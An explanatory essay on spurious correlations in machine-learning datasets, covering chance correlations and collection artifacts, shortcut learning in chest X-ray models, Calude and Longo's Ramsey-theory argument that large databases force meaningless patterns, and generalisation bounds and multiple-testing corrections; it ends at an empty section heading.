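# Spurious correlations in large datasets: what size guarantees and what learners exploit

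## Datasets, learners and two kinds of spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is an association in data that no longer holds when someone relies on it. The problem is old in statistics, but it matters more now that machine-learning programs predict from whatever associations they find, often in datasets too large for anyone to read through. Researchers disagree about whether larger datasets make the problem better or worse. Some cite theorems of Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, which show that every large enough dataset contains regular patterns, even if coin tosses produced it. Others answer that more examples eliminate chance patterns, or that most of the harm comes from the way people collect data. Much of this dispute depends on what the words mean, so the definitions come first.

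### Tables, learners and tests

A dataset can be laid out as a table. Each row is an example, such as a patient, a photograph or a film review, and each column is a feature, a property recorded for every example. One further column holds the label, which is the thing to predict. The number of examples is written n and the number of features p. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so p is 3,072, and the label is one of ten classes such as "frog" or "truck". Other tables have far more columns than rows. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) used gene-activity data with 90 people as rows and 47,292 features. A learner can also use more properties than p counts, because it can compute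 some that no column lists, such as whether two neighbouring pixels match.

"Correlation" has a loose sense and a narrow one, as Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out. Loosely, two columns correlate when a change in one tends to go with a change in the other. The narrow sense is a number, usually Pearson's correlation coefficient:

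r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two columns' entries in row i, and x̄ and ȳ are the column averages. A row adds to the numerator when both its entries lie on the same side of their averages, and subtracts from it when they lie on opposite sides. The denominator rescales the result to between −1 and 1. The coefficient measures only how close the relation is to a straight line. Bell and Wang's example of a relation that bends is the number of people drinking coffee on a Montréal terrace, which rises with the temperature until every table is full.

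A learning algorithm, or learner, takes the table with its labels and returns a rule, or model, that assigns a label to any row, including rows outside the table. The rule's training error is the share of the table's rows that it labels wrongly. A low training error is weak evidence that the rule will work on other rows, because infinitely many rules reproduce every label in the table but label other rows differently. Practitioners therefore keep a random selection of rows out of training and use them as test data from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between the rule's error on its training data and its error on fresh data from that source.

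All this assumes that old and new rows are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a condition that Sterkenburg and colleagues call crucial to the theory. In practice, people use the model at another hospital, in another country or simply a year later. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in which people use the model. A small generalisation gap does not guarantee that the model will perform well after such a shift.

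### A coin and an X-ray marker

Suppose a researcher has chest X-rays from 20 patients, ten with pneumonia and ten without, and adds a column of coin tosses, one per patient. By chance, heads comes up for eight of the sick patients and two of the healthy ones. The correlation between the tosses and the diagnosis is 0.6, and the rule "heads means pneumonia" is right for 16 of the 20 patients. A single column of tosses has only about a 1 in 170 chance of matching the diagnosis for at least 16 patients. But if the researcher searches 200 such columns, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them will.

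This is a chance correlation, which exists only in this sample. If the researcher tosses the coin again for 20 new patients, the rule will be right for about ten of them.

Suppose a hospital uses a portable machine to X-ray its sicker patients in bed, and the staff who run that machine place a small marker in the corner of each image. Among 1,000 images, half of them from patients with pneumonia, the marker appears on 450 of the pneumonia images and 50 of the others. The correlation is 0.8, and a rule that predicts pneumonia only when the marker is present is right for 90% of the images. This association is a collection artifact, meaning that it comes from how people gathered the data and would recur in new data gathered the same way. The rule would fail at a hospital with a different practice, such as putting a marker on every image.

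| Rule | Original data | Fresh sample, same source | Hospital that marks every image (half its patients sick) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads means pneumonia | 80% right | about 50% | about 50% |
| Marker means pneumonia | 90% right | about 90% | 50% |

A fresh sample therefore shows that the coin's correlation is spurious, but gives the researcher no evidence about whether the marker's is. Enlarging the original sample has the same effect, because as rows accumulate the coin's correlation shrinks towards zero while the marker's converges to 0.8.

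The marker has a real counterpart in a study of chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect the disease. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The networks were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two and 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

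Their follow-up experiment is better evidence. They built training sets of equal size that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at each, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and did nearly as well in Indiana, at 0.732. When they strengthened the link between hospital and disease by setting the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Zech and colleagues stress that this is not ordinary overfitting, because all these scores come from images outside the training set.

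The study is best known for finding a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Bell and Wang, among others, describe the pneumonia network itself as relying on the token, but the heatmaps that highlighted it came from a separate network trained to identify the hospital. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough for that separate network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the corner would probably not have hidden which hospital the image came from.

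*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates "sampling-induced" correlations, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds, from "world-induced" ones, such as the water behind those birds. The world-induced kind fits the two-way division less neatly, because waterbirds do spend more time on water and nobody made a mistake in collecting the pictures. But the background behaves like the marker. The correlation recurs in every fresh sample of birds photographed where they live, fails for a landbird in front of a lake, and would break if a collector deliberately varied the backgrounds, so here the term "collection artifact" includes it.

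### What authors mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, whether it arose by coincidence or because a third variable drives both. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, traces this sense to a 1954 paper by Herbert Simon. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something else. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. The most common idea, in 126 papers, was that a spurious correlation fails to generalise to unseen data, while 104 papers said it was irrelevant to the task. Fewer papers described it as one that a human would not use or that caused social harm, and many papers combined several of these ideas.

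A correlation that is spurious in the causal sense can still be useful for prediction. The range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon drives both. Brightening the sky would not move the sea, but a model that used moonlight to predict tides would do fairly well and continue to do so. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) also define spurious correlations by the lack of a causal link, and in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* they prove for their setting that such correlations can improve performance on data from the same source. Eisenstein partly reconciles the causal definition with the aims of prediction. A change of setting usually alters how often things occur together but not the underlying mechanisms, so non-causal links are more likely to break. If reviewers in one town love pizza, "pizza" predicts a good review there but perhaps not in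 the next town, whereas "delicious" means much the same in both.

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, wanted a definition that didn't depend on any theory of the subject matter. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a "randomly" generated database. They describe this definition as very restrictive, and it doesn't fit the examples above well. Coin tosses can produce any pattern, including one that reflects a real cause in real data. If the definition covers only patterns that coin tosses are likely to produce, it excludes the X-ray marker, because coin tosses would almost never produce a correlation of 0.8 across 1,000 images. Fan and colleagues use a related but more workable notion, the correlation that a sample shows between variables that are actually independent. This correlation can become large when there are many features and few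 examples.

The broadest definition comes from research on language. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, including the one between "amazing" and a favourable film review, because a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a hostile review. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) compare this with a more intuitive definition, under which a correlation is spurious if the feature goes with the label for no apparent reason. They find this definition appealing but subjective. If "cat" is a sign that one sentence contradicts another, that is plainly an accident of how people wrote the sentences, but people could disagree about "not".

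From here on, a spurious correlation is an association in the data, either a chance correlation or a collection artifact, that does not hold where the learner will be used. This is close to Eisenstein's informal definition, "useful in the training data but unreliable in general". Similarly, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, explain that these associations are called spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. The definition here differs by referring to where the learner will be used. Bell and Wang fairly complain that researchers seldom say which new conditions a correlation should survive, and no correlation survives all of them.

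The drawback is that the same correlation can be spurious for one user and sound for another. The marker, for example, is a decent guide within a hospital whose practices never change. It also sometimes takes thought to identify where a model will be used. Chest tubes treat a collapsed lung, so they appear in many images with that diagnosis. Zech and colleagues warn that a network that relied on the tubes might do well on every hospital's archives but miss the collapsed lung of an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department.

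### Shortcuts

A correlation is a fact about data, and a learner may or may not use it. A learner that does may end up with a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term "shortcut" for such a rule.

Their toy demonstration trained a small neural network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position instead of shape. The training pictures gave it no basis for choosing between the two. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

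Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts in a nested scheme. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data. Some of those fail on new data from the same source, as the coin rule does, which is overfitting. Among the rules that still work on such data, shortcuts fail when conditions change, as the marker rule does, while the intended rule continues to work. Under this definition, a rule based only on a chance correlation is not a shortcut. The scheme also allows for harmless artifacts. For example, a convolutional network is largely insensitive to position by design, so it could not have learned the star-and-moon shortcut.

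### Three views of size

Calude and Longo argue that size itself is the problem. Ramsey-type theorems guarantee regularities in any large enough database, so the more data people search, the more meaningless correlations they will find. In statistical learning theory, as Sterkenburg and colleagues present it, size helps, because if a learner chooses among rules of limited flexibility, a large enough sample very probably brings training error as close to true error as one likes. On the third view, the problem is how the data are collected. Gardner and colleagues show in a simple model that drawing more data by the same biased procedure leaves the bias unchanged.

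The second and third views are compatible in principle, since one concerns chance correlations and the other artifacts. The first is harder to reconcile with the second. Part of their disagreement is mathematical and concerns how much regularity the theorems guarantee in datasets of the sizes people use, and whether the number of candidate patterns grows faster than the number of examples that could refute them. The rest requires experiments to determine which of the available patterns neural networks learn, and whether more data or larger models make them rely less on shortcuts.

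## The view that size alone guarantees meaningless patterns

Calude and Longo argue that a large enough database contains regularities no matter what it records, so finding one is not evidence that it means anything. They were replying to Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, who wrote in his June 2008 essay *The End of Theory* that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". Anderson argued that scientists no longer had to form and test hypotheses. They could give their data to very large computers, let statistical algorithms find the patterns and act on the results, because "correlation supersedes causation".

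Anderson may not have believed the claim. His essay credited Peter Norvig, Google's research director, with the maxim "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig calls this a silly statement that he never made, and reports that Anderson later told him, "I was going for a reaction." Norvig agrees that large datasets make new kinds of model possible, but points out that even a very simple prediction rests on some theory. Someone who sees 513 heads in 1,000 tosses and expects about half of the next tosses to be heads assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect the coin.

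Longo (2017) complains in *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* that many cancer researchers now collect all the data they can on genes, proteins and metabolism, and hope that correlations will replace a theory.

Calude and Longo accept that people have made good use of correlations they could not explain. Some astronomers could predict solar eclipses reliably by about 1200, and Chinese doctors noticed in the tenth century that a mild smallpox infection could prevent a severe one. The theories that explained these facts came centuries later and also gave people grounds to reject other correlations, such as a supposed link between the direction of a comet's tail and the emperor's chances in battle.

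### Equal digits at equal spacing

The mathematics comes from Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure must be to guarantee some kind of order in it. Ronald Graham and Joel Spencer summarized the main idea in the subtitle of a 1990 *Scientific American* article: "Complete disorder is an impossibility."

Calude and Longo begin with strings of digits. In the string 01100110, the 0s are at positions 1, 4, 5 and 8 and the 1s are at positions 2, 3, 6 and 7. Neither group contains three equally spaced positions, such as 1, 4 and 7. But adding either digit in ninth place creates three equally spaced positions with the same digit. A 0 gives 0s at positions 1, 5 and 9, and a 1 gives 1s at positions 3, 6 and 9.

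All 512 strings of nine binary digits contain three equal digits at equally spaced positions. Suppose a string didn't, and that its positions 4 and 6 held the same digit, say 0. Then positions 2, 5 and 8 would each have to hold a 1, because a 0 in any of them would form an equally spaced triple with positions 4 and 6. But positions 2, 5 and 8 are themselves equally spaced, so positions 4 and 6 can't hold the same digit in such a string.

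Suppose instead that positions 4 and 6 differ. Position 5 matches one of them, and since reading the string backwards swaps the two, it is enough to consider strings with 0 at positions 4 and 5 and 1 at position 6. (Exchanging 0s and 1s throughout changes nothing.) The other digits then follow one by one:

| Position | Must be | To avoid three equal digits at |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 3, 6, 9 |
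| 7 | 1 | 5, 7, 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 5, 9 |
| 8 | 0 | 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |

This time positions 2, 5 and 8 all hold a 0, so the attempt fails again.

Bartel van der Waerden proved the general result in 1927. For any k, and any number of different digits, every sufficiently long string contains k equal digits at equally spaced positions. For strings of 0s and 1s, the van der Waerden number W(k;2) is the smallest length at which every string has this property. For example, W(3;2) = 9. Calude and Longo give the same value, although their definition, read literally, would make it 8.

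Answering a yes-or-no question about each entry in order turns a dataset into a string of this kind. Suppose an analyst compares two share prices, writing 1 for each day on which they moved in the same direction and 0 for every other day. After nine days the record must contain three equal digits at equal spacing, even if the two companies have nothing to do with each other, and a long enough record must contain a hundred. This is a forced regularity, a pattern that a theorem guarantees in every dataset above some size, whatever its content. Calude and Longo imagine a data miner who marks the months in which marriages and drownings are correlated, sees the marks recur at regular intervals and takes this for a law. In *Spurious, Emergent Laws in Number Worlds*, Calude and Svozil (2018) call such regularities "laws from nowhere".

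These laws are useless for prediction. If a coin produced the string 011001100, which has 0s at positions 1, 5 and 9, the chance of another 0 at position 13 is 50%, the same as at any other later position. Van der Waerden's theorem guarantees that a long enough string contains four identical, equally spaced digits, but they may be 1s, or they may be in a different place with a different spacing.

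### Six people at a party

Ramsey's own theorem concerns relations among the members of a set, regardless of the members' order. In its best-known case, which can be proved in four steps, any party of six guests includes either three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to each other.

1. Choose one guest, Ann. Each of the other five is either an acquaintance of hers or a stranger to her.
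2. At least three of the five must be on the same side of this division, since two on each side would make only four people.
3. Suppose that Ann knows three of them, Bob, Carol and Dev. If any two of these know each other, those two and Ann are three mutual acquaintances. If no two of them do, Bob, Carol and Dev are three mutual strangers.
4. If Ann instead has three strangers among the five, the same argument works with "acquaintance" and "stranger" exchanged.

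Five guests are not enough. If they sit at a round table and each knows only the two people beside them, any three include a pair who know each other and a pair who don't.

With six guests there is always a second such trio, as Calude and Svozil mention. Pawliuk and Waddell (2017), in *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, build a statistical method on this kind of count. They use A. W. Goodman's 1959 theorem, which gives the minimum number of uniform trios (all mutual acquaintances or all mutual strangers) in a group of any size. For six people the minimum is two of the 20 possible trios, and for large groups it approaches a quarter of all trios. They propose that only regularity above the minimum is potentially meaningful.

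They applied this to the records of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 votes in 1984. Two members counted as similar if their records differed on no more votes than a set cutoff. With a cutoff of nine, 27.1% of trios were uniform (all similar or all dissimilar), while the minimum possible for a group of 435 is 24.8%. With a cutoff of three, 85.8% were uniform.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because under such a strict cutoff most pairs count as dissimilar, and that alone makes most trios uniform. If a fair coin toss decided each pair, 25% of trios would be uniform on average, and a biased coin would produce more. The forced minimum is only slightly below that 25%, so exceeding it proves little. Pawliuk and Waddell also compare their data with random graphs, which is a better test.

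### From parties to databases

Ramsey's theorem generalises the party result from pairs, trios and two kinds of relation to any numbers. For any group size m, number of categories c and target size b, there is a threshold. If a set has more members than the threshold, then however someone sorts its groups of m members into c categories, the set contains b members whose groups of m all belong to the same category. Mathematicians call the categories colours. For the party, m and c are both 2, b is 3, and the threshold is 5.

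For pairs and two colours, the proof repeats the step that began with Ann. We pick a person from the set, see which colour links them to more of the others, and discard everyone linked to them by the other colour. At least half of the others remain, and we repeat the step with someone from these. Each person picked is therefore linked by a single colour to everyone picked later. After 2b − 1 picks, this colour is the same for at least b of the people picked, so all the links among those b have that colour. A starting set of 4^b people is large enough for this.

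Calude and Longo apply the theorem by treating the entries of a database as the members of the set and reading "the same colour" as "correlated". The colour of a group of entries is the result of a test of whether they belong together, for example because their values are close or rose at the same time. Any test can be used, since the theorem holds for every way of assigning colours. It also holds for every set, including one filled by throwing dice. In Longo's plainer version, one chooses how many variables must correlate, for how long (every minute for a year, say) and how many categories there are, and can then compute a size above which every database contains such a correlation. He concedes that this size is "truly 'huge'", and the practical force of the argument depends heavily on how large it is.

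Reading "colour" as "correlated" is also a problem. If one colour stands for entries that go together and another for entries that don't, a large collection of unrelated entries satisfies the theorem too, just as three strangers satisfy the party result. The theorem therefore guarantees uniformity, which may be a uniform absence of correlation. Calude and Longo say that nobody can know in advance which colour will turn up, but they don't discuss this case. The theorem also doesn't refer to correlation in the narrow statistical sense of Pearson's coefficient.

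### Why almost every long string is random

The theorems apply to all large databases, including those that record a real law of nature, so Calude and Longo also use the theory of algorithmic complexity to show that most correlations are spurious. The algorithmic complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million 0s in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A string is incompressible if no program shorter than the string itself can print it. Mathematicians call such strings random because they have most of the properties that people expect of coin tosses. Compression software such as zip similarly searches a file for regularities and uses them to write a shorter description.

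A simple count shows that few strings can be compressed much. Let n be the number of digits in a string (here it does not count examples) and let a be a fraction between 0 and 1, chosen so that an is a whole number. Compressing a string by more than an digits, or bits, means finding a program for it with fewer than (1 − a)n digits. Programs are themselves strings of 0s and 1s, so there is at most one program with no digits, two with one digit, four with two digits and so on. Altogether there are at most

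1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^((1−a)n − 1) = 2^((1−a)n) − 1

short enough programs. Each prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^((1−a)n) of the 2^n strings of length n can be compressed this much. As a share of all the strings, that is less than 2^(−an).

Among strings of 1,000 digits, the share that can be compressed by more than 10% is less than 2^(−100), or about one in 10^30. Calude and Longo's example uses strings of 2,048 digits and a saving of 13.6%, which is typical of file compression. The probability that a random string can be compressed this much is less than one in 10^82, and there are roughly 10^82 hydrogen atoms in the observable universe.

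They then argue that since nearly all long strings are random and all of them contain regularities, nearly all large databases are random and contain regularities. They define any correlation in a randomly generated database as spurious, so they infer that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious. Calude and Svozil go much further, suggesting that the laws scientists have discovered may themselves be patterns of this sort, "local and not universal".

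A random string can contain a forced regularity without contradiction, because the regularity does not help to compress the string. To use it, a program would have to specify which digit repeats, where the pattern starts and how far apart the digits are, and in an incompressible string this information takes up all the space that the pattern saves. Calude and Longo conclude that no definition of randomness for strings can exclude every regularity.

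The inference from random strings to spurious correlations is the weakest part of the argument. The count gives every possible string the same weight, which is right for coin tosses, but real data come from a world that has structure. Calude and Longo's own example suggests such structure. If files typically shrink by 13.6% when compressed, and a random string has almost no chance of shrinking that much, then typical files are not like random strings. The proof also counts databases, while the conclusion is about correlations. A single database can contain many spurious and many meaningful correlations, and the proof does not give their proportions.

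### Recurrence, and what follows

Calude and Longo make a separate argument about data from a lawful process, where one might hope that the past will repeat itself. Henri Poincaré proved that if a system follows a fixed rule that preserves probabilities, it will almost certainly keep returning to any set of states that it has visited and that has a probability above zero. In 1947 Mark Kac showed that the average wait for a return is one divided by the probability of that set. Suppose that one urn holds 100 numbered balls and a second urn is empty. Every second, someone draws a number from 1 to 100 at random and moves that ball to the other urn. All the balls will eventually be back in the first urn, but this is only one of 2^100 equally likely arrangements, so the average wait is 2^100 seconds, or about 3 × 10^12 times the age of the universe. Calude and Longo also cite work showing that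 the wait grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe a system. Anyone who relies on recurrence therefore needs an immense database, to which the Ramsey-type theorems apply. However, useful predictions rarely require an entire state to recur. After ten minutes, a forecast that each urn holds between 35 and 65 balls would nearly always be right.

Calude and Longo conclude that the slogan "correlation supersedes causation" is mathematically wrong. They argue that a bigger database only increases the risk of taking a meaningless regularity seriously. In their words, "Too much information tends to behave like very little information." They cite the economist Gary Smith, who had already remarked that someone who searches hard enough can find statistical relevance even in tables of random numbers. They add that no algorithm can distinguish correlations that exist only because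 of a database's size from other correlations.

But they mention data mining's many successes in science, and they say that large databases are useful for testing hypotheses as well as for suggesting them. They conclude that data mining can enrich the scientific method but cannot replace it. They do not estimate how often a working analyst will be misled, and theorems about what must exist somewhere in a database could not provide that estimate.

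Olivier (2020) goes further in *Digital forensics and the big data deluge*, arguing that since size alone guarantees patterns, it is generally impossible to distinguish real knowledge from patterns that had to exist anyway, and that evidence from patterns in big data is "tenuous at best". This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorems. Investigators of computer crime look for anomalies, such as an extremely long web request, which is often an attempt to break into a server. Such a request is suspicious because people know how long requests exploit a flaw in server software, and that knowledge does not come from the size of a log file.

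Olivier's main court case does not involve big data either. An English court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after an expert witness put the chance of two natural deaths in one family at about 1 in 73 million. The witness had squared an estimate for one death, 1 in 8,543, as if the two deaths were independent. Clark went free in 2003 after a second appeal. The case is a good warning against reading too much into a pattern, but the pattern consisted of two deaths, and no Ramsey-type theorem guaranteed it.

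### Cicero's objection to divination

Calude and Longo conclude that scientists need theory to decide which correlations to trust, but they don't say how scientists should decide. In *The Fate of Explanatory Reasoning in the Age of Big Data*, which cites their paper, the philosopher Frank Cabrera proposes a requirement based on Cicero's dialogue *On Divination*. Cicero's brother Quintus defends divination, including the reading of animal entrails, by citing its successes. Cicero's own character, Marcus, is willing to grant the successes for the sake of argument, but he asks what could connect the liver of a sacrificial ox with the future.

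In Cabrera's version, predicting one kind of event from another is rational only if, given what one already knows, a causal or lawlike connection between them is plausible. One may cause the other, directly or through intermediate steps, or a third thing may cause both. He rejects a strong reading that requires good evidence for one particular explanation, because it would rule out a lot of sensible reasoning. For example, people can reasonably expect heavy smokers to get lung cancer more often without knowing how smoking causes it. He defends a weak reading, which requires only that some causal explanation is still plausible. He doesn't say how probable an explanation must be to count as plausible, so it is unclear how weak this requirement is.

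His main example, from the philosopher Elliott Sober, is that British bread prices and the sea level in Venice have both risen over the past few centuries. The two are strongly correlated, but no plausible story connects them, so Cabrera thinks it would be irrational to predict one from the other. Such a prediction would keep working for as long as both keep rising, but it would depend on the two trends, and the bread prices would add nothing to it.

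 That is true, but the prediction then depends on the two trends, and the bread prices add nothing to it.

Sober and William Roche have made an argument that seems to favour Anderson's side. Suppose that 30% of people in a good sample were heavy smokers, but 70% of those with lung cancer were. The probability that a given lung cancer patient smoked heavily is then 0.7, and it stays at 0.7 when one learns that smoking would explain the cancer. In symbols,

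Pr(H | O and E) = Pr(H | O),

where H is the hypothesis that the patient smoked heavily, O is the observation of cancer, and E is the statement that H would explain O if both were true. Cabrera accepts the equation for cases like this one, where the probabilities come from frequencies in a sample. His answer is that the equation takes for granted that the frequencies will hold for new patients. If there were no possible connection between smoking and cancer, the 70% would be a coincidence, and nobody should expect it to continue. Explanation thus plays no part in the calculation, but people need it to justify relying on the numbers.

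An opponent could say that fresh data would justify this just as well. If entrails kept predicting defeats in new trials, it would be unreasonable to keep insisting that no connection was possible. Cabrera's weak requirement can accommodate this, because repeated success would make some unknown connection more plausible, but then much of the justification that he attributes to background knowledge would come from the data.

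Requiring a causal explanation also excludes coincidences better than it excludes artifacts of data collection. The X-ray marker easily meets the requirement, because hospital staff use a portable machine for sicker patients, but the correlation fails at a hospital with a different practice.

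## The view that more examples remove chance correlations

Ramsey-type theorems guarantee that patterns exist, but they don't give the likely strength of the correlation between two unrelated columns. Statisticians can calculate that strength, which shrinks as the number of rows grows.

### The size of a chance correlation

Suppose we rescale two independent columns so that each has an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1. Their Pearson correlation is then the average product of the two entries across the n rows. Because the columns are independent, each product has an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n products has a variance of n and a typical size of √n. Dividing by n gives a typical correlation of 1/√n.

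This is 0.1 for 100 rows and 0.01 for 10,000. For normally distributed columns, the formula quoted in *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) implies that the squared correlation averages exactly 1/(n − 1), and the square root of that is almost the same as the figures above.

However, someone who searches many columns will notice the largest correlation, not a typical one. Its size follows from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities.

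1. For reasonably large n, the probability that one chance correlation is stronger than t, in either direction, is at most about e^(−nt²/2).
2. With p features, the probability that any of them correlates with the label more strongly than t is therefore at most about p · e^(−nt²/2).
3. This limit equals 1 when t = √(2 ln p / n), where ln is the natural logarithm. It falls quickly for larger t, so the largest correlation is rarely much above that value.

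| Rows (n) | Typical chance correlation | Largest of 1,000 | Largest of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.053 |

The union bound gives a fairly tight upper limit on the largest correlation. Fan and colleagues prove that, for p mutually independent features and n rows, n times the square of the largest correlation centres on 2 ln p − ln ln p. For 1,000 features and 100 rows, this puts the largest correlation at about 0.34. They warn that the result can fail for heavy-tailed data, in which a few extreme values dominate.

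Calude and Longo's claim that a bigger database only increases the risk of error therefore holds when the database gains columns, but not when it gains rows. If the number of rows stays at 100, adding features brings the largest chance correlation ever closer to 1, whereas adding rows to a fixed set of features brings it towards 0. Adding rows has the stronger effect, because the correlation depends on the number of features, p, only through its logarithm. Going from 1,000 features to a million doubles ln p, so twice as many rows cancel the effect. Chance correlations could still persist if the number of patterns a learner considers grows fast enough relative to the number of examples.

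### From features to rules

Learners usually combine features, which makes chance correlations more likely. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows in simulations that the best combination of just four irrelevant columns can correlate very highly with a target. The calculation therefore has to cover every rule that a learner might return.

Let H be a finite set of rules, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and let |H| be the number of rules in it. Let δ (delta) be an acceptable probability of being misled, such as 0.05. If the n training examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

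|error on fresh data − training error| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derive bounds of this kind in two steps. For a single rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the two errors differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). The union bound multiplies this by |H|. Setting the product equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

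The guarantee must cover every rule because a learner chooses its rule after seeing the training data and tends to choose one whose accuracy on those data is high by chance. With 1,000 rules and δ = 0.05, the margin is 23 percentage points for 100 examples and 2.3 for 10,000. With a million rules, the margin for 10,000 examples would rise only to 3.0.

The guarantee is stronger for rules that make no training errors, because a single mistake eliminates a rule from that group. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases makes no errors on n examples with probability at most e^(−εn). *From Approximation to Emergence* uses this to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule with no training errors has a true error of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.1%.

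The bound becomes useless when there are too many rules. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) considers all 2^(2n) ways to assign two labels to 2n possible inputs. A sample of n examples leaves at least half of these inputs unseen. If the labels are arbitrary, a rule that fits the sample perfectly is no better than a guess on the unseen inputs, so its expected error across all inputs is at least a quarter. The bound is consistent with this error because its margin is then more than 80 percentage points.

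Counting every possible setting of a large neural network's parameters gives a far larger number. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes how to avoid this by replacing ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). Here P(h) is the weight of rule h, chosen before seeing the data, and the weights of all the rules add up to 1. If training arrives at a rule with a large weight, such as one with a short description, the guarantee is tight no matter how many other rules the network could represent.

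*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the generalisation gap for language models whose size grows in proportion to their training text. The bound depends on the number of parameters per token (a word or part of a word), how much the model's prediction error varies, and how much accuracy the model loses when its parameters are stored in fewer bits. As such models grow, parameters per token stay constant and the other two quantities fall, so the upper bound on the gap falls.

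All these results assume that the training data and the data the model is later used on come from the same source. The X-ray marker can meet the conditions of any of these results and still mislead the model at a hospital that marks every image.

### Test data and corrections

Held-out test data remove the need to count rules. If nobody looks at the test rows until the learner has chosen a rule, those rows test only that rule, so |H| = 1. With m test rows, the margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). At δ = 0.05, this is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 test rows and 1.4 for 10,000, even if the rule is a network with billions of parameters.

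An analyst who wants to use every row to look for patterns can instead demand stronger evidence for each pattern. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable probability of a false alarm by the number of patterns tested. By the union bound, the probability of any false alarm is then at most the original figure. With the 200 columns of coin tosses, each column would have to pass a test that a random column passes with probability of at most 0.05/200, or one in 4,000. A random column matches the diagnosis for at least 16 of 20 patients with probability of about one in 170, so 16 matches would not be enough, and a column would need 18.

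The threshold will also make the analyst miss real but weak associations. With 1,000 features and 100 rows, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to pass. With 10,000 rows it only has to exceed about 0.045, so the analyst misses fewer of them.

Fan and colleagues offer a correction for rules that combine several features. They keep the real feature columns, replace the label with random noise, and find the highest correlation that any combination of s features achieves with the noise. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of highest correlations that arise by chance. They call a fit to the real label a spurious discovery if its correlation is no higher than, for example, the 95th percentile of that distribution.

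In the gene-activity data, a standard selection method picked 25 features to predict the activity of one gene, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. A rough calculation suggests that pure noise could match this. The best of 47,292 random columns would explain about a fifth of the variance among 90 people. Another column would explain about a fifth of what remained, and after 25 such steps less than 1% would be left, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.99. Real genes often vary together, so strong chance correlations are somewhat less likely among them than among random columns, and a calculation that uses the real columns accounts for this.

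### Searching until something passes

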